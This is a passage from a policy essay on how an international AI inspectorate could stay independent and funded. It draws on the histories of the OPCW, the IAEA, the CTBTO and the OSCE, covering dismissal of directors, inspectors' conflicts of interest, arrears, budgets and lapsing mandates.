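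Bustani took the case to the tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international organisations. Migalhas, a Brazilian legal news site, reproduces his argument that "lack of confidence" was an extremely vague reason and that the conference had bowed to political pressure. The tribunal sided with him in *Judgment No. 2232* of July 2003, reasoning that officials of an international organisation can't be independent if its members may dismiss them whenever they like. It awarded him his pay for the rest of his term and €50,000 for moral injury.

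It is debatable whether a court should decide such cases. *Casenote*, a legal commentary on the judgment, points out that the head of an international organisation is more than an employee. Governments may have good reason to want a head they can work with, as a parliament does with a minister. But an inspectorate is different, because a head who does the job properly will sooner or later anger a powerful member.

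The judgment also came too late to protect the organisation. Bustani's successor had been in office for nearly a year, and every later director knew that the United States had been able to get a director removed. An AI body's treaty should therefore list the grounds for dismissal, such as serious misconduct, and require an independent panel to hear the case before the members vote. It could also require two thirds of all members, instead of two thirds of those voting. In 2002 that would have required 97 votes, about twice as many as the United States got. Such a rule would also make it harder to remove a bad manager, so the members would need other remedies, such as the power to put an outside administrator in charge of the accounts.

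### The nuclear agency's director as a candidate

Governments can also influence the head of an inspectorate by offering a better job. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, spent much of 2026 campaigning to become UN Secretary-General while still running the agency. To win the Security Council's recommendation, a candidate needs nine votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States (Xinhua, *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates*, 2026). Grossi was therefore seeking support from governments with a direct interest in his agency's reports.

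His chances had faded by the end of November. In the tenth informal poll, seven Security Council members encouraged his candidacy and eight discouraged it, three of them with vetoes (Infokava's *UN Security Council fails for 10th time to pick Guterres successor*). He was still one of seven candidates on 2 December (TASS's *Former Ecuadorian foreign minister withdraws from race for UN secretary-general*). By then, two diplomats thought Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates was close to securing the post (The Straits Times' *Ecuador’s Espinosa quits UN chief race as Nusseibeh gains ground*).

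The most serious charge against Grossi comes from Iran. In the days before Israel's attack in June 2025, he repeatedly said he couldn't be sure that Iran's enrichment programme was entirely peaceful. The National's *Rafael Grossi hits out at 'absent' UN in global wars* (2026) reports that Iran accused him of giving Israel an excuse to attack. The Iranian news agency Mehr says he failed in his duty to be impartial and to condemn the attacks. Albeu's *After Guterres at the UN* reports that Russia thinks he exceeded his authority in Ukraine, and that China has reservations about his close relations with Washington.

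Grossi's defenders can reply that his statements about Iran were accurate. He said Iran had not given "credible answers" about three undeclared sites it had used until the early 2000s. Keeping quiet because Israel might use his words would also have been a bias. His personal diplomacy has had results too, including local ceasefires that let engineers repair the infrastructure of Ukrainian nuclear plants. His critics are mostly governments at odds with Washington, and they may have noticed a real bias or may just dislike what his inspectors report.

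No public evidence shows that Grossi changed a report to win votes. Argentina nominated him only in November 2025, months after the statements that angered Iran, though he had talked about running before that. But any candidate has an incentive to avoid offending the five countries with a veto on the Security Council. Offending Iran, which has no vote there, does a campaign less harm. Readers of the agency's reports cannot tell whether caution towards one of the five reflects the evidence or the campaign. In 2025 the UN General Assembly asked candidates with posts in the UN system to consider suspending their work while they campaigned, but did not require it.

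One of Grossi's rivals, Ivonne Baki, proposed that the next Secretary-General serve a single five-year term, so that they could make tough decisions without worrying about re-election. The same rule would suit the head of an AI inspectorate, perhaps with a longer term of six or seven years. A single term wouldn't remove the temptation of a different job, so the contract should also bar the head from campaigning for another international post while in office, and from working for a frontier AI company for some years afterwards. Some good candidates would refuse these conditions, but the body needs only one who accepts them.

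### Recruiting inspectors from AI companies

The engineers are harder to keep independent, because the body needs dozens of them. Most of the people who best understand how frontier companies test their models work for one of those companies or used to. Including shares, they can earn several times as much there as a senior UN official does. An international body can't match that, so it will have to attract people who already have enough money or care more about the work than about pay, along with young engineers who may hope that a company will hire them later.

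An inspector who used to work for an AI company may still own shares in it. Barring her from inspecting that company isn't enough, because it has so few competitors that a finding against one of them could also benefit her. If she owns shares in OpenAI, for example, she could gain from a finding that delays a Google model. The body should make inspectors sell such shares, but owners of shares in a private company often can't sell when they want to. A blind trust wouldn't help, because she would know what was in it. If she can't sell, she could sign over any further gain to a charity, so that her inspections could no longer make her richer.

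Once inspectors have given up their financial interests, the cooling-off rules for those joining from AI companies can be fairly mild. Suppose the body has 25 people who test models, and 12 of them recently left three frontier companies, four from each. A rule that barred those 12 from every inspection would exclude almost half the team, while one that covered only their former employer would exclude at most four people from any one inspection.

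The rules should be stricter when inspectors leave, since by then they know the secrets of several companies. A one-year ban on working for any frontier developer would let some of that knowledge go out of date. The body would have to pay people during the ban, or few would accept it. If a fifth of the 25 testers left each year, this would add about 20 per cent to the testers' salary bill.

The body should publish its inspectors' past employers and financial interests. Disclosure is easier than removing a conflict of interest, but it is a poor substitute because it can backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who earned more if they guessed too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more than those who didn't, and the people they advised didn't discount the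 advice enough to correct for it.

Mixed-nationality teams protect against pressure from any one government, as UNMOVIC found. An AI body could require that each team include people from several countries, and that its leader come from neither the inspected company's home state nor that state's main rival. But engineers from five countries could all have worked at Google, so the body also needs to mix former employers. Recruiting widely will also be hard, because experience with frontier AI is concentrated in a few countries, as weapons experience was.

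Fixed terms keep inspectors from growing too close to the companies they visit, but they also force out experienced staff. The chemical weapons organisation has long limited most of its staff to about seven years, and regularly loses people just as they have become good at the job. This loss might matter less for an AI body, because testing skills go out of date quickly, though knowing where a company keeps its logs and which of its managers answer questions frankly stays useful for longer. Staggered five-year terms would keep some of that knowledge in every team. If contracts are renewable, a panel should decide on renewals so that the body's head can't use them to punish inspectors for unwelcome findings.

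The inspectors also need protection when they write their reports. A company has to be able to correct errors and remove secrets, but each round of comments gives it a chance to weaken the conclusion. The team could deposit a dated copy of its draft with the body's legal office before the company sees it, then record each later change and the reason for it. If a member state suspected that somebody had softened a finding, an independent reviewer could compare the draft with the final report.

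An AI inspectorate could also depend on companies for its tools. An agent's logs can run to millions of lines, and inspectors will want an AI model to search them. The best models belong to the companies under inspection, so a team might have to use OpenAI's model to check whether OpenAI had broken a rule. UNSCOM similarly relied on American technicians to install equipment for it, and apparently never knew about the antennas inside. An AI body would do better to run an open model on its own machines and have people check a random sample of the logs by hand, even if the open model missed some things that a stronger one would find.

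## How the body is paid for and what makes it last

An inspectorate with honest staff and full legal access can still stop work because a large member hasn't paid. In November 2026, Sabrina Dallafior, the new director general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), told members that a quarter of its €83 million budget for the year was missing (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). She planned to pause operational activities in December, including trips to Syria, where inspectors have found large stocks of undeclared chemical weapons since the fall of Bashar al-Assad.

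The United States owed most of the missing money. The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) cites a weapons expert, Greg Koblentz, who said that by October the United States had paid only 20 per cent of its €17 million share. That leaves €13.6 million unpaid, about two thirds of the gap. The OPCW has spent all of the €8 million reserve it had for such cases.

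### Four sources of money

| Source | Existing example | What the payer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed contributions | The nuclear, chemical and test-ban organisations | Pay late, or not at all |
| Voluntary gifts | Much of the OPCW's work in Syria | Choose which work gets done, and stop at any time |
| Fees on companies | The American audit board | Lobby the government that approves the fees |
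| Endowment | The Crop Trust, which supports seed banks | Attach conditions at the start, but little afterwards |

Assessed contributions usually follow the UN's scale, which charges rich countries most. The test-ban organisation uses an adjusted version, according to VCDNP's *Governing the Atom* (2024). The contributions are a legal debt, but no court collects them. At the IAEA, a member loses its vote only once it is more than two years behind, so a government can pay eleven months late every year and still vote. Two former officials, John Carlson and John Tilemann, point out in The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* that losing the vote is the only penalty.

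Carlson and Tilemann say that the United States and China together owe 45 per cent of the IAEA's dues, and they call the two countries' late payment "bullying behaviour". They don't show that either government delayed a payment to influence a particular inspection. Some of the American delay is routine, because the United States has paid many of its international dues in the autumn, when its financial year begins, since the 1980s. But a director who runs short of cash every summer has a reason not to offend the two governments that could end the shortage.

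Voluntary donors have more direct influence because they choose what to pay for. A donor to an AI inspectorate could offer to fund extra tests of Chinese models and nothing else. Each grant might look reasonable, but after a few years the inspectors would know far more about Chinese companies than about others. Voluntary funding is also unreliable. The IAEA's plans for 2026 include €159.4 million of operational work that its regular budget doesn't cover, and voluntary cash contributions to the agency fell by 11.4 per cent in 2024.

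The American audit board gets most of its money from fees on listed companies and brokers, which came to about $400 million in 2025. A company can't bargain over its fee, because no auditor may approve the accounts of a company whose fee is overdue. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has more influence over the board, because it approves the board's budget every year. An international body has no power to tax, so each member state would have to collect fees from its own AI developers and pass them on. A state with AI developers could then withhold all their fees at once. So although developers would bear the cost, the fees would work much like assessed contributions for the inspectorate.

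An endowment gives the most independence because the body already has the money. But a body that spends 4 per cent of its endowment each year needs 25 times its annual budget before it opens.

A small group of states could also split the cost equally, as the three governments that fund the Sinai force do. Iraq had to let the UN pay inspectors out of Iraqi revenue, but no AI power would agree to that.

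### What the nuclear, chemical and test-ban bodies cost

The budgets below come from the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), the OPCW (2025) and the CTBTO, the test-ban organisation. The staff figures for the IAEA and the OPCW are approximate.

| Body | Budget for 2026 | Staff | Unpaid dues |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | €442.1 million, of which €171.4 million for verification | About 2,500 | €124.2 million in May 2026 |
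| OPCW | €82.9 million, of which €33.2 million for verification | About 500 | Most of a gap equal to a quarter of the budget, November 2026 |
| CTBTO | $139.3 million | 325 | About 16 per cent of the 2025 dues at the end of that year |

The test-ban organisation is expensive for its size because it maintains stations all over the world. CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat of the Preparatory Commission* (2025) puts its total resources since 1997 at about $3.1 billion, around 80 per cent of it for verification. Governments kept providing this money for nearly three decades even though the treaty is not in force.

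Members' dues have become less reliable recently. The CTBTO had collected about 95 per cent of its 2024 dues by the end of that year, but only about 84 per cent of its 2025 dues by the end of 2025. The EU (2026) called the rise in the IAEA's arrears unprecedented. According to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), the IAEA's director general said in June that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August, and more than half the members had still not paid. The agency was still sending inspectors out in September, so it must have received some money or found savings.

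Members can also shrink an inspectorate without missing a payment. The IAEA's 2026 budget is the same in euros as its 2025 budget, which the agency counts as a cut of 3.8 per cent a year because prices rise. The G-77 and China (2026), which speak for developing countries, have objected to the freeze. At the OPCW, members approved 210 inspections of chemical plants for 2026, about an eighth fewer than the usual 241. India disputed the accounting, arguing in *Agenda 10(e)*, a statement to the organisation's executive council, that the same flat budget could have paid for all 241.

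Late payments can also cause a problem by arriving after the year's work is over. The OPCW can't spend them then and has to treat them as a surplus, which belongs to the members unless they vote to let the organisation keep it. In November 2025 they let the OPCW keep €3.4 million that had built up this way in 2023, to be spent mainly on security and Syria. The test-ban organisation's members let it keep less than half of a $26.1 million surplus.

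The UN had an even stricter rule, which required it to credit members for unspent funds even when it had never received the money. Guterres called this a "Kafkaesque cycle" in a letter quoted in Macao News' *The UN is on the verge of financial collapse* (2026). In June 2026 the General Assembly suspended the rule for a four-year trial, according to Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026). During the trial, the UN will return unspent funds only if it has the cash.

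This will slow the loss of cash but not bring in the missing dues. By the end of April 2026, members owed about $2.8 billion to the UN's regular budget, and the UN had started the year with no reserves (Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* (2026)). UN officials said early in the year that the United States owed $2.19 billion. Some of the nonpayment is deliberate, and better accounting rules can't help when a large member wants the organisation to be smaller. Guterres wrote that governments had formally announced they would not pay certain dues, and American diplomats praised the smaller 2026 budget as "common sense reform" (IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*).

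### The yearly cost of inspecting ten developers

The OPCW's figures give a rough price for a visit to a private company. If the €33.2 million for verification paid only for the 210 industry inspections, each would cost about €158,000. At that price, an AI inspectorate that visited each of ten developers once a month would spend €19 million a year on its 120 visits, or about $21 million at the exchange rate Reuters used in November.

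The OPCW's verification money also pays for work other than industry inspections, which makes this estimate too high, but the estimate also leaves out offices, managers and lawyers, which are in a different part of the budget. Dividing the OPCW's whole budget by 210 inspections gives €395,000 each, and at that rate the 120 visits would cost about $52 million.

The cost estimate also depends on which organisation it is based on. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports more than 3,000 IAEA verification activities in the field in 2024. At that rate, the agency's 2026 verification budget comes to about €57,000 per activity. This is roughly a third of the lower OPCW figure, probably because many are short checks at familiar plants.

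A national AI institute gives a very different answer. Britain's spends about $80 million a year, if the Associated Press comparison with the American institute is right. Nobody outside knows exactly how that money divides between developers, so the next steps are guesses:

1. Half the budget, $40 million, pays for testing frontier models. The rest pays for research, grants and advice to ministers.
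2. The tests cover five developers in depth, at $8 million each.
3. Ten developers therefore cost $80 million.
4. An international body needs another quarter for site inspectors, secure buildings, lawyers and translation. The total is $100 million.

If the institute covers eight developers in depth rather than five, the total falls to about $63 million. If it covers five but spends three quarters of its budget on testing, the total rises to $150 million.

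The gap between $21 million and $100 million has several causes. Overheads account for $31 million of it, the difference between the two OPCW figures. Pay is another cause. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the salaries of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000, and those of senior engineers at frontier AI companies at $500,000 to $3 million. Employing 80 technical staff at $400,000 each instead of $130,000 would add about $22 million, bringing the OPCW-based estimate to $74 million.

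The remaining $26 million would have to cover computing power and new tests. AI inspectors would have to revise their methods for each generation of models, whereas chemical inspectors can use a method for decades. Visits to AI companies are therefore only a small part of the work, and founders who budget by the number of visits will run out of money.

An annual budget of about $100 million is more realistic. That is slightly more than the OPCW's budget and would cost twenty governments an average of $5 million each. A levy on companies would average $10 million per developer. An endowment would have to be $2.5 billion, which probably only the AI companies or their owners could give. If they did, few governments would believe the inspectors were independent.

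### What the survival studies found

Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, a political scientist at Cambridge, made one of the first systematic counts of how often international organisations end. Her *Death of International Organizations* (2020) covers more than 500 that states had founded since 1815, nearly four in ten of which no longer existed. A later study, *What Kills International Organisations?*, found that outside shocks such as wars were a leading immediate cause of such endings, and that organisations were less likely to survive if they were new, had few members or lacked a central structure.

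In *Institutional Design for a Post-Liberal Order* (2021), Maria Debre and Hylke Dijkstra tested whether design features such as flexible rules or the size of the secretariat predicted which of 150 organisations died between 1815 and 2014. Only the size of the secretariat had a statistically significant effect: organisations with more staff lived longer. Debre and Dijkstra think that a large staff can notice threats, find allies and adapt its work.

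A larger staff may help an organisation survive, but states also give more staff to organisations they value, and they are less likely to close those. Organisations that last fifty years have also had more time to hire. Researchers can adjust a survival analysis for factors such as age or number of members, but they can't easily measure how much governments want an organisation to exist. If governments don't want an inspectorate, doubling its staff would mostly make it more expensive.

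An organisation can also survive without doing much. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), Julia Gray classed about 52 per cent of the international economic organisations she examined as functioning, 10 per cent as dead and 38 per cent as "zombies", which still existed but made little progress towards their goals. Most data would count an AI inspection body as a survivor even if it only collected forms and never visited a company.

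Ranjit Lall therefore studied performance instead of survival. His *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017) used donor governments' evaluations of about 50 organisations, along with a survey of the organisations' staff. Organisations performed better when their staff could set the agenda and make decisions without interference from individual states. Formal rules did little to secure this freedom. Staff were more likely to have it where their organisation had working alliances with other bodies, such as charities and companies, and did work too technical for diplomats to control closely.

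Lall's data cover a single period, so they can't show whether autonomy or good performance came first. Governments might leave an organisation alone because it is already doing well. Most of the organisations work on aid, health or development, and donors judge them partly by how well they manage money. A good inspectorate might get poor ratings from governments whose companies it had criticised.

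Founders can still use these studies to decide what to worry about. A new AI body with twenty members would be both young and small, two features associated with early closure. Its founders can't make it older, but they can recruit more members. They can also give national institutes and university researchers a regular role in developing its tests, so that more people would object if a government tried to close it.

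### How the monitoring mission in Ukraine ended

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has 57 members, including Russia, Ukraine and the United States, and takes nearly all its decisions by consensus. In March 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, all the members agreed to send unarmed civilian monitors to Ukraine. The monitors later watched the ceasefire in eastern Ukraine with patrols, cameras and drones, and published their reports. By 2022 the mission employed more than a thousand people.

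The first mandate of the OSCE's monitoring mission in Ukraine lasted six months. The members then extended it repeatedly, in later years for twelve months at a time, and each extension needed Russia's consent. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and the OSCE evacuated the mission's international staff. On 31 March Russia refused another extension, and the mandate expired. Four weeks later the OSCE announced that it was closing the mission.

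Some Ukrainian employees had remained in areas that Russia and its allies controlled. Separatist authorities arrested several of them that April, and a court in Luhansk later sentenced two of them to 13 years in prison, although the OSCE insisted that they had immunity for their official work.

A permanent mandate would have preserved an organisation with staff, equipment and a legal status, ready to resume work if the fighting stopped, although it would not have kept the patrols going during the invasion. Russia was able to end the mission without anyone else's support by withholding its agreement when the mandate was due for renewal. It had ended a smaller OSCE mission at two Russian border crossings in the same way six months earlier.

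The OSCE's budget needs consensus as well, and Russia, Armenia and Azerbaijan have each blocked it. In March 2026 the members finally agreed on a budget of about €123 million, more than a tenth below the 2021 budget, according to The Organization for World Peace's *OSCE Resolves Long-Standing Fiscal Deadlock In A New 2026 Budget* (2026). Since November 2022, donors have voluntarily funded an OSCE support programme in Ukraine. This has let the OSCE continue some work there without Russia's consent, but only work that donors wanted to pay for.

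### Mandates that lapse and mandates that continue

The UN Security Council has lost investigators in a similar way. From 2009 a panel of experts reported to it on how states were breaking the sanctions against North Korea, and the Council had to renew the panel's mandate every year. In March 2024, after the panel had begun to report on North Korean arms in Ukraine, Russia vetoed the renewal, and the panel closed at the end of April. Eleven countries set up a replacement outside the UN that October, but it doesn't report on the Council's behalf.

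The UN Security Council set no expiry date on the mandate of its inspection commission for Iraq. The commission carried out its last inspection in March 2003 but existed until June 2007, when the Council voted to close it. In those four years its staff studied satellite images of weapons sites and wrote a history of Iraq's weapons programmes. Critics could fairly object to the expense of keeping the commission after inspections had ended. But the open-ended mandate also meant that the United States, which did not want the inspectors to return after the invasion, could not end the commission by simply letting its mandate lapse.

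Renewal dates force governments to ask whether a body is still useful, and some states will join only if they know the commitment will end. But governments can review a body without giving it an expiry date. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention hold a review conference about every five years, and the OPCW continues whether or not they agree on anything. An AI body could hold similar reviews and close only if two thirds of all its members voted to.

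The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used the same idea for sanctions. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A veto therefore could not stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned a month later. Russia and China refused to recognise them, so the rule set the legal default but could not make every state follow it.

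### Withdrawal, and membership without payment

Nearly every treaty of this kind lets members leave. A state must give three months' notice to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 90 days' notice for the Chemical Weapons Convention, and six months' notice for the test-ban treaty once it is in force. Governments insist on exit clauses because they don't want to bind their successors forever. A treaty without an exit clause might attract few members, and members that wanted to leave could stop cooperating anyway.

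North Korea showed how little a notice period can achieve. In March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it had only that one day left to wait. Other governments still disagree about whether the withdrawal was valid, but inspectors have not been able to act on that disagreement.

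The United States has recently left organisations on a much larger scale. In January 2026 President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies, including the UN's climate treaty and its climate science panel. The United States left the World Health Organization the same month, still owing about $260 million in dues. Its withdrawal from UNESCO takes effect at the end of December.

The IAEA and the OPCW were not on the January list, but a member that stayed in the OPCW still caused a crisis there. A government that pays late keeps its vote and its access to the reports for up to two years, whereas it would lose both by withdrawing. Late payment is therefore a more likely threat to an AI inspectorate than an American or Chinese exit, at least until a finding badly embarrasses one of those governments.

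UNESCO's experience of losing a major funder is mildly reassuring. In 2011 the United States stopped paying its 22 per cent of the budget after UNESCO admitted Palestine. UNESCO cut programmes and posts but survived. The United States formally left in 2018, returned in 2023 and agreed to pay more than $600 million in arrears, then decided in 2025 to leave again. An organisation can replace some of an absent member's money, but if the United States left an AI inspectorate, the inspectorate would lose its access to American companies and could not replace it.

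### What founders can write into the statute

| Problem | Rule in the statute | What still depends on governments |
|---|---|---|
| The largest payer stops paying | No member pays more than 15 per cent, and the reserve equals the largest share | Refilling the reserve |
| Members can't agree on a budget | Last year's budget continues and rises with inflation | More money for more work |
| Dues arrive late | The body keeps unspent money, and members lose their vote after one year | Whether a rich state cares about its vote |
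| One member wants to close the body | The mandate continues until two thirds of all members end it | Cooperation with the inspectors |
| A member leaves | A year's notice, during which inspections and dues continue | Honest behaviour during that year |

The reserve is the easiest of these to get right. The OPCW's €8 million reserve was less than half the American share, so one late payer could exhaust it. The IAEA would need about €199 million to cover a year without dues from its two biggest payers, the United States and China. An AI body with a $100 million budget and a 15 per cent limit on any member's share would need only $15 million to cover a year without its largest payer.

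The limit on shares means that other members must pay more than they would under the UN's scale. Japan, Germany and Britain might reasonably ask why they should subsidise the United States. In return they would get protection from American influence, but their finance ministries may not accept that argument every year.

International bodies that have kept their members' support usually give them something useful between crises, since no statute can make governments want inspection reports. Data from the nuclear test-ban monitoring network help with tsunami warnings, and the IAEA helps poorer members with cancer treatment and farming. An AI inspectorate could warn every member in confidence about security flaws its tests uncover, such as a way for agents to break into hospital networks. A health minister who received such a warning would have a reason to defend the subscription, even in years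 when the inspectors find no company in breach.
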